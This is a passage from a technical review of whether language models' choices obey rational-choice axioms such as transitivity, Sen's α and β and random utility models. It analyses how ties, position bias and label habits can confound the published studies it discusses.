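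Other reversals don't fit that habit. In one content moderation case, the model preferred removing a post to suspending the user, but chose suspension when the menu also offered approval. With the options ordered from mildest to most severe, its choice moved from the first of two to the last of three. A tie could still explain this reversal, but only with a more complicated tie-breaking rule.

#### What 20 repeats can and cannot rule out

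PrefGraph also asked about each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7. Only 8% to 12% of menus produced more than one answer, and PrefGraph concludes that the inconsistency is "structural rather than noise". This means that few of the menus were ties broken by a fair coin, because 20 fair flips all agree only about twice in a million attempts.

A model that gives the same answer twenty times may still be breaking a tie by habit. When Buchanan and Foster offered GPT-4o Mini two identical portfolios, it named the same letter almost every time, even at temperature 1, so one would expect twenty identical answers from it on a tie. PrefGraph does not report reordering the options, which could have exposed such a habit.

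The repeated answers also made it possible to test random utility models, in which each choice maximises a utility that varies from one occasion to the next. These models allow a chooser to settle ties at random, but adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. In the four scenarios with complete data, between 30% and 90% of cases passed, depending on the scenario and the instructions. A language model that broke ties by taking the second option would fail this test too, because a new option can move an old one into second place.

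If near-ties caused most of the failures, clear-cut cases should pass more often. They did for job applications and procurement. In content moderation they passed least often, but some of those failures had a different cause. When a post was severe and the menu offered only mild actions, GPT-4o-mini sometimes named a harsher action that wasn't on the menu. PrefGraph counted these answers as violations of SARP, although they suggest a strong preference for the missing action.

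### Removing and adding options

*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small open models that recommended films: Llama 3.1 (8B), Mistral (7B), Qwen2.5 (7B) and Phi-3.5-mini. Two of the conditions in the test come from Amartya Sen and concern what happens when a menu shrinks or grows.

Contraction consistency, or Sen's α, requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it and is drawn from the original. If a film is the best of ten, it is also the best of any three of those ten that include it. Expansion consistency, or Sen's β, applies when a chooser picks two options from a menu as equally best. If more options are added, the chooser must still pick both or neither, so a better film may displace both of them but not just one.

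Someone who ranks some options as tied satisfies both α and β if they can name all the best options. Under forced choice they must name only one, and ties can then lead them to violate α, just as with WARP, because they may name one of two tied films from a large menu and the other from a smaller one. Forced choices can't violate β, because it applies only when someone picks two options from the same menu.

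| Condition | Violation rate across the four models |
|---|---|
| Sen's α (contraction) | 37–65% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Sen's β (expansion) | 4–6% |

Since β can't be violated when only one option is chosen, its violation rate must come from lists of several films or from a different version of the condition. One common variant requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined, and ties can cause violations of that variant.

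Upadhyay interprets the results as evidence of a gap between fluent recommendations and logical coherence, but tie-breaking would also produce the contrast between the first and third rows. Tie-breaking can violate α when only two films tie at the top of a menu, but it can create a cycle in pairwise choices only when at least three films tie. Someone who picked at random would violate α half the time when two films remained and two-thirds of the time when three remained, which is roughly the range of the four models' violation rates. Many films are about equally good recommendations for a given viewer, so near-ties are likely to be common. The violation rates alone can't distinguish near-ties from a real change of preference when the menu changes.

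### Asking for amounts

A researcher can also fit a model of noisy choice, in which near-ties can go either way. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked language models for a probability and a decision, then estimated how heavily the models would have to weigh each kind of error to explain their decisions. Many of the language models were fairly coherent, but they were often poor at describing the objectives their decisions implied or at adopting the ones a user specified.

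Asking for an amount avoids the forced choice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others presented two items with prices and asked how much to add to or subtract from the second price to make the person indifferent between them.

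The two types of answer should agree. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $350 for flight A and $480 for flight B, and the fares are $300 and $400. Flight A then leaves the traveller $50 better off and flight B $80 better off, so B's price would have to rise by $30 to make the offers equally good. If B already cost $430, the offers would be tied and the correct answer would be zero, which lets the model report the tie without having to choose a flight.

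Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the average answers with the best-fitting utility function, which could assign any dollar value to each item. They tested nine groups of questions per model. Five models failed on all nine, and Qwen 3.6 failed on four.

| Model | Typical error: flights | Typical error: apartments | Typical error: hotels | Pairs where the two question types disagreed | Pairs where they favoured opposite offers |
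|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 1 of 48 |

The errors are percentages of the average listed price. Qwen had the fewest statistically clear disagreements but the largest error on hotels, which suggests that its answers varied more from call to call, making disagreements harder to detect.

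The last column counts only pairs in which both types of question showed a clear preference, but in opposite directions. Sampling noise around a tie would rarely produce that result. Such reversals were uncommon, so a single ranking of the offers might still fit most of the answers, even though a single set of dollar values doesn't. Ford and colleagues set a stricter standard than SARP or GARP, which only require the order of the options to be consistent.

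They also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person no matter how much they have already spent. Someone with a tight budget might violate this assumption and still have a valid utility function. Because the models were estimating another person's tastes, the results show how consistent those estimates are, not what the models themselves prefer.

Models may still be inconsistent when differences in value are small. In four extra examples, Ford and colleagues changed one feature of an offer in steps and added up each model's answers across the steps. For all six models, the total was further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. A model that rounded small differences to zero could produce this pattern, like a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two.

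## Can one noisy ranking explain a model's repeated pairwise choices?

If every answer counts as a strict preference, a language model that chooses A in 14 of 20 samples and B in the other 6 has made inconsistent choices. Most sampled records would fail a consistency test for this reason alone, so researchers often look at frequencies instead. They write P(x, y) for the probability that the model chooses x when offered x and y, and test whether a single ranking with added noise could produce all these probabilities. The result depends heavily on the kind of noise they allow.

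### Transitivity for probabilities

Suppose a model names x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for how often it should name x over z. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives three versions:

- **Weak:** P(x, z) is at least 1/2.
- **Moderate:** P(x, z) is greater than the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z), or all three are equal.
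- **Strong:** P(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

If P(x, y) is 0.6 and P(y, z) is 0.7, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least 0.5, moderate requires it to be above 0.6, and strong requires it to be at least 0.7. Strong transitivity implies moderate, which implies weak (*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015).

Weak transitivity depends only on which option wins the majority of samples, while strong transitivity also depends on the size of the majority. If x is better than y and y is better than z, x and z differ more than either of the other pairs, so the model should choose x over z more reliably than it chooses x over y or y over z.

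### Which kinds of noise satisfy it

Random utility models differ in the noise they add to each option's utility. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) describes the two best-known versions. The Thurstone model uses normally distributed noise, while the Bradley-Terry model uses Gumbel noise and is equivalent to logistic choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the utility of x is 0.5 higher than that of y, and the utility of y is 1 higher than that of z, the chooser takes x over y 62% of the time, y over z 73% of the time and x over z 82% of the time.

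Both models assume that each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability of choosing x over y then depends only on the gap between their utilities, and it rises as the gap grows. If x has at least as much utility as y, and y at least as much as z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. It is therefore at least as large as either, and strong transitivity follows. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) treats models based on score differences as a subclass of models that satisfy strong transitivity.

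The argument fails if some options have noisier utilities than others. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 4, 2 and 0, with independent normal noise. The standard deviation is 7 for x, perhaps because its description is vague, and 1 for y and z. The chooser picks x over y 61% of the time, y over z 92% of the time and x over z 71% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the chooser to pick x over z at least 92% of the time, yet a single ranking by average utility still predicts the more frequent choice in every pair.

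Independent noise can even violate weak transitivity. Makhijani and Ugander use a set of four dice to show this:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

If each roll is an option's utility on one occasion, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3.

The general random utility model allows any noise that never gives two options exactly the same utility. Each draw of utilities therefore ranks all the options without ties, so the model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings, from which the chooser draws one for each choice. For example, a chooser might use x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x and z ≻ x ≻ y equally often. Each ranking is transitive, but the chooser would pick x over y, y over z and z over x each two-thirds of the time.

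Even a mixture can't produce every pattern. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. Averaging over rankings gives the condition

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options, taken in any order. With up to five options, probabilities that satisfy this condition always fit some mixture. Larger sets need further conditions.

### Three tests and a triple for each

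Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, apply three tests to language models:

- **Weak utility:** there is a single ranking that each choice follows with probability at least 1/2.
- **High certainty:** there is a single ranking that each choice follows with probability at least 9/10.
- **Mixture:** some mixture of rankings gives exactly the observed probabilities.

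With seven options, they ran the mixture test by having a computer search for a suitable mixture of all 5,040 possible rankings.

| P(x, y) | P(y, z) | P(x, z) | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
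| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

High certainty always implies weak utility, but neither guarantees a pass on the mixture test. In the third row, the model always names x over y and y over z. Every ranking in a mixture must therefore put x above z, so no mixture can explain the model naming z over x even 10% of the time. In the fifth row, by contrast, a mixture explains a majority cycle that no single ranking fits.

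### Where ties fall

A chooser who settles a tie by coin flip picks each option with probability 1/2. One tied pair is enough to fail the high-certainty test, even if the chooser is certain about every other pair. A chooser can therefore fail this test simply because two options are equally good.

Coin flips between tied options never make a model fail the mixture test, as long as the researcher knows the true choice probabilities. The model chooses as if it were drawing a ranking that breaks every tie at random. Even a model with no preferences can pass, because using any ranking half the time and its reverse the other half also gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen.

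Ties cause more trouble for the weak utility test because its threshold is 1/2. When two options are exactly tied, sampling error puts the observed frequency of choosing either option below 1/2 about half the time. As with majority votes, collecting more samples doesn't help. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober warn that many probabilistic versions of transitivity have this kind of boundary problem and need special statistical methods.

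The weak utility test and weak transitivity can also disagree when a choice probability is exactly 1/2. In one of Wasson and colleagues' examples, P(x, y) = P(y, z) = 1 and P(x, z) = 1/2. The ranking x ≻ y ≻ z passes the weak utility test, which only requires the model to name the higher-ranked option at least half the time, so a tie is compatible with either order. The example fails weak transitivity, which also requires ties to fit with the other choices. Because the model names z over x half the time and x over y every time, it would have to name z over y at least half the time, but it never does.

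The choice of test matters when researchers estimate choice probabilities by counting answers. Suppose three options are tied and the chooser flips a fair coin 20 times for each pair. The observed frequencies fail weak transitivity about 40% of the time but fail the weak utility test only 14% of the time. The rates differ because ten-to-ten splits are common. The mixture test fails less than 1% of the time. To fail it, the three frequencies around the cycle would have to sum to more than 2 or less than 1, and fair coin flips make the sum about 1.5.

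A model that always names the first option will fail all three tests if the pairs appear in the rotating order (x, y), (y, z) and (z, x).

### Ten Llama models choosing gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested weak transitivity and the mixture of rankings on ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Half were base models, which only continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, which are further trained to follow instructions. The models chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, each in six formats.

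Many of these choices were close. In the set that includes this pair, neighbouring gambles differ by only 6 to 13 cents in expected value, the average amount a player would win.

The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and pooled the answers. They then calculated Bayes factors to compare how well two statistical models predicted these data, one that required transitivity and one that allowed any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

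Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were from tests of the mixture model and one was from a test of weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the same format, which showed chances as percentages and prizes with dollar signs.

The low failure count is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because ties and position habits would also pass. A model that always chose the first gamble would split every pair ten to ten when the two orders were pooled. A model that chose as if by a fair coin flip would also tend to split pairs exactly ten to ten, because Song and colleagues reset the random seed before each question and reused the same list of seeds. A seed that led the model to answer "1" in one order should also do so in the other, where "1" is the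 other gamble.

Suppose that all choice probabilities are equally plausible before seeing the data. The Bayes factor is then the posterior probability of the transitive region divided by that region's share of all possible choice probabilities. For five options, Song and colleagues put this share at 12% for weak transitivity and 5% for the mixture. If every pair splits ten to ten, the data don't favor either option in any pair, so the Bayes factor for weak transitivity stays close to 1. The Bayes factor for the mixture comes close to its maximum of about 20, because probabilities near 1/2 easily fit a mixture.

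Song and colleagues found that the mixture consistently explained the base models' choices better. They suggest that further training made the chat and instruct models' answers more variable. The base models may instead have mostly ignored the gambles and answered by position or at random, which would favour the mixture just as strongly. When the researchers let one base model write freely, it produced "I choose Gamble 1", "I choose Gamble 2" and "I choose neither" in succession.

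### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a very different conclusion using strong transitivity in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open models every pair from sets of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented the items in both orders, and sampled each question repeatedly.

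For every three items, they measured how far P(x, z) fell below the minimum that strong transitivity requires, counting zero when it met the minimum, and averaged these shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfalls, so they simulated 1,000 datasets from a single noisy ranking fitted to each model's choices. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task.

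In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. It ranged from a median of 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

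#### What the rejection rules out

Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires independent, identically distributed noise, but the dice are a counterexample for random utility models in general. Ok and Tserenjigmid also found counterexamples in data from people, where 4 of 26 participants violated weak transitivity but still fitted a random utility model.

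The results therefore count against a single ranking with equal noise for every option, but they don't rule out one in which the model is much less certain about some options than others. A Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, can violate strong transitivity if each option has its own amount of noise.

In the simulations, Chawla and colleagues also approximate the probability of choosing one item over another as a function of the difference in their Borda counts (each item's average win rate against all the others). They justify this for items with similar underlying scores. If some items are nearly tied and others are far apart, the same difference in Borda counts can correspond to very different choice probabilities, so the simulated shortfalls may be wrong.

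#### Can position still explain the cycles?

When Chawla and colleagues held the order fixed, they numbered the items and put the lower-numbered item either always first or always second. With either order, as with alphabetical lists, a model that breaks exact ties by naming the first option never produces a cycle.

Near-ties can still create cycles. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0, 1.2 and 2.4 logits, and being listed first adds 2 logits. With the lower-numbered item first, logistic choice gives these results:

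| Pair, in the order shown | First item's lead, in logits | How often the model names the first item |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2, 3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1, 3 | −0.4 | 40% |

Position outweighs value when two items are close in value but not when they are further apart. Item 1 therefore beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, although the values never change. Putting the higher-numbered item first removes this cycle, but it would create one among three items whose values fall as their numbers rise. Both fixed-order analyses could therefore show violations.

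The pooled data are less prone to this problem. In the example, averaging the two orders gives 64% for item 3 over item 2, 64% for item 2 over item 1 and 79% for item 3 over item 1, which satisfies strong transitivity. If position adds the same amount to every choice, the averaged probability still depends only on the difference in value between the two items and rises with that difference.

But the pooled data combine four wordings, each of which might produce a different ranking. Averaging the two orders within each wording would address both problems. Even then, a position effect that varied from pair to pair could cause violations, and Buchanan and Foster found that position effects in models do vary with the options.

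#### Labels that stay with the pair

Labels are another possible cause. Chawla and colleagues replaced "A" and "B" with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the two letters once per pair and keeps each letter with the same item in every wording, order and sample. Suppose two jokes are tied, one is labelled "K" and the other "T", and the model favours the letter "K". It will then keep choosing the joke labelled "K", and repeated sampling will make the result look like a clear preference.

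Because each pair gets its own letters, this habit would favor one option at random in each pair, and the same option in every sample. Three tied jokes would then form a cycle one time in four. Fixing the order or averaging over it would not remove the cycle. Teng and colleagues found that changing only the letters can change a model's answer, so the effect could matter. Drawing new letters for every sample would reduce it.

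### Do several rankings predict better?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. In each component of the mixture,

P(x, y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the difference between the two items' scores in that component, and α is the probability that the model ignores the scores and flips a coin. The α term applies equally to every pair, so it represents occasional random answers and not ties. If two items are tied, their scores are equal and P(x, y) is 1/2 whatever the value of α.

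To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers withheld every answer for one fifth of the pairs and predicted those answers from the rest, repeating this until each pair had been withheld once. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for the self-driving car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Label habits can't easily explain these gains, because the random letters on the other pairs contain no information about the withheld pairs.

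The comparison doesn't establish that there are several rankings, however, because the single-ranking models gave every item the same noise. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver ranks third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. A single ranking with high noise for Denver might predict the answers about as well. Testing the mixture against a Thurstone model with separate noise for each item would help settle this. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence for the components.

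The mixture also leaves many of the violations unexplained. The researchers calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single component has all the weight. It was 1.00 in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet all eight violated strong transitivity more than the simulations predicted. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, had a single ranking for the self-driving car dilemmas, with children and pregnant women placed above executives and criminals, but its excess shortfall was about 3 percentage points. Uneven noise, near-ties combined with position, or labels could explain such cases, but several rankings can't if the fitted mixture contains only one.

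The two factual tasks have correct answers, so the items aren't tied the way two equally good jokes might be. But a model that has no information about two isotopes has no basis for naming one over the other, and may choose between them the same way it chooses between tied items.

#### Is a mixture one utility function?

Ok and Tserenjigmid question whether an individual is rational just because a mixture fits their choices. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time to choose between a firmly Republican and a socialist position on the same issues. A random utility model fits this behaviour perfectly, but most people would call the politician inconsistent.

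If a language model behaved like this, it would name each option half the time whenever its two rankings disagreed. A model that valued those options equally and flipped a coin would give the same frequencies. A researcher who starts a new conversation for every question and records only how often each option wins can't tell the two models apart.

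## Does averaging over presentation orders remove tie-breaking or hide inconsistency?

Many researchers deal with position bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. This works well against a steady advantage for one position. But it makes some unequal options look tied, and the averaged data no longer show how often the order changed the answer.

### Averaging both orders

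For each pair of outcomes they tested, Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers from a model, ten in each order, and recorded the share that went to each outcome. Under this method, a model that always answers "A", whichever outcome has that label, gets a 50–50 split, and a model that chooses at random gets the same split on average.

They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives every outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. It predicts

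P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. By default, the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring pairs with similar estimated utilities.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs the researchers had held back. The same kind of model fitted to simulated coin flips predicted 50.3%. Confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in a pair, averaged 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin flips, about what 20 fair flips should give. Cycles among three randomly chosen outcomes became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of cases for the largest ones.

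These figures limit how often position can decide GPT-4o's answers. A pair on which it always names A has a confidence of 50%, so with an overall average of 90.3%, at most 19% of the pairs can be like that. The share is probably lower among all possible pairs, because the researchers concentrated on close ones. But the cycle rate describes averaged preferences, so the same models could produce more cycles if a researcher asked each question once, in one order.

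### Does "always A" mean "no preference"?

When GPT-4o has no clear favourite in a pair, it often names A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to name B. Critics pointed out online that the order of the options sometimes influenced the choice more than the options themselves, and questioned whether the study was measuring preferences at all. Mazeika and colleagues responded with an appendix arguing that models have learned to express indifference in forced-choice questions by always naming the same letter.

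As evidence, they report that across many models, utilities fitted to both orders predicted held-out preferences markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They also report that GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, regardless of which option came first. When the amount was $3,000, it chose whichever option was labelled A in both orders.

The better fit is a good reason to average, but it is weak evidence of indifference. A Thurstone model has no term for position, so removing any position effect should improve its predictions. The improvement would be just as large if the language model had a definite preference in every pair and position outweighed its weaker preferences.

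The car example also fits a weak preference. If GPT-4o always prefers more money to less, only one exact sum can tie with the car. Mazeika and colleagues tried three round numbers, and it would be a coincidence if one of them were that sum. More likely, there is a range of prices around $3,000 where the difference in value between the car and the money is too small to overcome the advantage of being option A. The car can't tie with every price in that range, because then the prices would tie with each other.

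Buchanan and Foster's placebo menus showed that most models name the same letter almost every time when both options are identical. A real tie therefore usually produces an order-decided pair. The appendix's argument also depends on the converse, that an order-decided pair is usually a tie, which the placebo menus can't show.

The indifference reading also conflicts with another of the study's conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues treat the rising confidence of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. But complete preferences can include ties, so if small models name the same letter in both orders because they are indifferent, their preferences could already be complete.

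Some defenders of the study were only partly right when they replied that order is just another source of variation, which a random utility model already allows for. The noise in a Thurstone model varies from one answer to the next, so it averages out over repeated samples, but a position effect pushes every answer in the same direction until the order changes.

### Recovering the difference in value

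With access to the logits, a researcher can separate value from position, provided that position has the same effect in both orders. Let v be the value of x minus the value of y, and let b be the premium that an option gets for coming first. Both are in logits, and b is negative if the model favours the second position. The first option's lead over the second is then

- v + b when x comes first
- −v + b when y comes first

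Half the difference between the two leads is v, and half their sum is b. The premium can differ between pairs.

One critic reported that GPT-4o-mini, asked to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30, chose the money 68% of the time when the money came second. When saving the person came second, the model chose that 99.999% of the time. The second option therefore led by 0.75 logits in the first case and 11.5 in the second. Half the difference gives an advantage of 5.4 logits for saving the person, and half the sum gives an advantage of 6.1 logits for the second position. Without the position effect, the model would save the person 99.5% of the time.

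If GPT-4o-mini did answer this way, calling the pair a tie would be badly wrong. But the example isn't solid evidence about the model. The study's first author tried the same prompt and got the life-saving answer more than 95% of the time, and when the critic reran it, the rate switched between about 40% and 90%.

The result also depends on whether the researcher averages shares or logits. In the example, averaging the two shares gives 66% for saving the person, while averaging the logits gives 99.5%. The table shows the averaged share for the better option under logistic choice.

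| Difference in value, in logits | No position premium | Premium of 2 | Premium of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 51% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 56% |

Averaging preserves the direction of the preference because the better option always gets more than half the answers. But a large premium makes a clear preference look like a near-tie, and 20 answers per pair are too few to distinguish 50.3% from 50%. If the premium varies between pairs, their shares aren't comparable, because a utility difference of 4 can give a lower share than a difference of 1.

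#### When position helps one option more

The formula fails if x gains more from coming first than y does. If x gains b(x) and y gains b(y), half the difference between the two leads is v + (b(x) − b(y))/2. For example, if x gains 3 and y gains 1, the formula overstates v by 1. A researcher who has only the two orders won't notice the error, because two measurements can't determine three unknowns.

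There is some evidence that this happens. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) asked three models to compare job applicants' résumés and to choose a wall colour for a child's room. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The study compared options of similar quality, but if an option's own quality determines its premium for being listed first, the formula would exaggerate a good option's advantage over a poor one.

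If each option's premium is the same in every pair, the corrected numbers still form a ranking, because each option's value plus half its premium acts as a utility function. This ranking can put two options in the wrong order if their values are close.

### Close options that look tied

At temperature zero, averaging over presentation orders can create ties that no utility function fits. Suppose x is worth 2, y is worth 1 and z is worth 0, and being presented first adds 1.5 to an option's value.

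| Pair | Answer with the better option first | Answer with the better option second | Averaged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | Tie |
| y and z | y | z | Tie |
| x and z | x | x | x is better |

If x ties with y and y ties with z, x should tie with z. The averaged record breaks this rule, although the values behind it are consistent. A coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two has the same pattern of preferences.

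Asking each question only once can be worse. Suppose the model picks x over z in either order, but picks y over x when y comes first and z over y when z comes first. If both of those orders occur, its choices form a cycle even though no options are exactly tied. With random orders this happens one time in four, the same rate as when three options are tied and a fair coin decides each choice, so we can't tell from the cycle rate whether the options were tied.

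Fitting one utility model to many options can recover some differences in utility that don't show up when comparing a single pair. A fourth option worth 0.2 would lose to x in both orders but to y in only one, which is evidence that x is better than y. Mazeika and colleagues' method uses this kind of indirect evidence, so it may rank two options correctly even when their direct comparison came out 50–50.

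Yin and colleagues tested directly whether a model can have a preference between options even when their order decides its choice. At temperature zero, the model chose the colour in the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and quality level. When the researchers repeated the comparisons at temperature 1 and pooled the two orders, eight of the twelve combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour.

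They explain the result with two options worth 5 and 5.1 and a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction affects the first option's score, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 62.5% of the time, so the preference becomes visible.

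Yin and colleagues call a preference "fragile" if the order overrides it at temperature 0 but it reappears at temperature 1. They treat a pair as a tie only if the pooled share at temperature 1 is exactly one half. By this standard, most of the order-decided colour choices weren't ties. The other four combinations may have been ties, or the preferences may have been too weak to detect with that many samples.

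The distinction matters to anyone who uses the model's answers. If a model picks the first of two equally good applicants, the employer loses nothing, though the choice may be unfair to the second. But if one applicant is better and the model's preference is fragile, the order can make it pick the worse one. Randomising the order would treat the applicants more evenly, but at temperature zero the model would still pick the worse one half the time.

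### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues argue that averaging can create consistency that wasn't there before. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers took the situations from an existing collection and arranged them in six blocks from most to least severe. For instance, a boy throwing rocks at cows was in a more severe block than a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler.

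Each block had one situation per principle, making 21 pairs. The researchers showed each model every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the two answers from the first token, with reasoning off, so random sampling did not affect the choices.

They applied the weak utility, high-certainty and mixture tests to each of the 60 sets. The weak utility test was passed by 36 sets, the high-certainty test by 8 and the mixture test by 13. The last column of the table, based on a comparison of their published rankings, gives the number of pairs whose direction reversed when the presentation order changed. It covers only the blocks where a model had a single ranking in each order.

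| Model | Weak utility, of 12 | High certainty, of 12 | Mixture, of 12 | Reversed pairs, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 to 2 (five blocks) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 to 3 (four blocks) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 18 and 20 (two blocks) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 17 and 20 (two blocks) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 (one block) |

Sixty percent is a high pass rate for the weak utility test because only 0.24% of the possible ways to answer 21 pairs fit a ranking. In the two sets that GPT-5.2 failed, a single group of three principles caused the failure.

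Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the weak utility and the mixture tests. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averaged data although none of its individual sets had passed. The four models agreed that violations of physical care were worst and violations of loyalty least bad. For DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking of the principles didn't match the ranking from any individual set. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matched its ranking in the fourth block, which was the same in both orders. Wasson and colleagues call the apparent hierarchy an "aggregation artifact".

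#### Small swaps and complete reversals

The figure of 26 out of 30 combines very different changes. When GPT-5.2's ranking changed, only one or two pairs of neighbouring principles swapped places, as one would expect from a modest position effect and a few near-ties. DeepSeek's rankings changed only slightly more.

For the other three models, reversing the presentation order reversed almost the whole ranking. In the fourth block, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst in the original order and second from last in the reversed order.

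Position bias doesn't explain these large reversals well. In the original order, Grok's and Gemini's rankings resemble GPT-5.2's and change from block to block in similar ways. Gemini's ranking in the fifth block is identical to GPT-5.2's, so the answers in that order seem to depend on the situations. A habit of naming the first situation could produce such a ranking and its reversal only if the original lists nearly always put the worse situation first. A mistake in matching the reversed answers to the situations would produce the same pattern. Wasson and colleagues have published the raw probabilities, so other researchers can check for this.

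#### Why the averages pass

Wasson and colleagues average over six blocks as well as two orders. A model can reasonably rank loyalty differently when the disloyal act is different, so two blocks with different rankings don't contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues average only answers about the same pair of outcomes. The aggregation artifact therefore shows the risk of pooling different questions, but it doesn't directly test averaging over orders.

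A direct test would average choices over the two presentation orders within each block. GPT-5.2's published rankings show that the model would pass the weak utility test in at least five of its six blocks. The pairs that reversed were always neighbours in the ranking, so the averaged choices form a ranking whatever the average is for those pairs.

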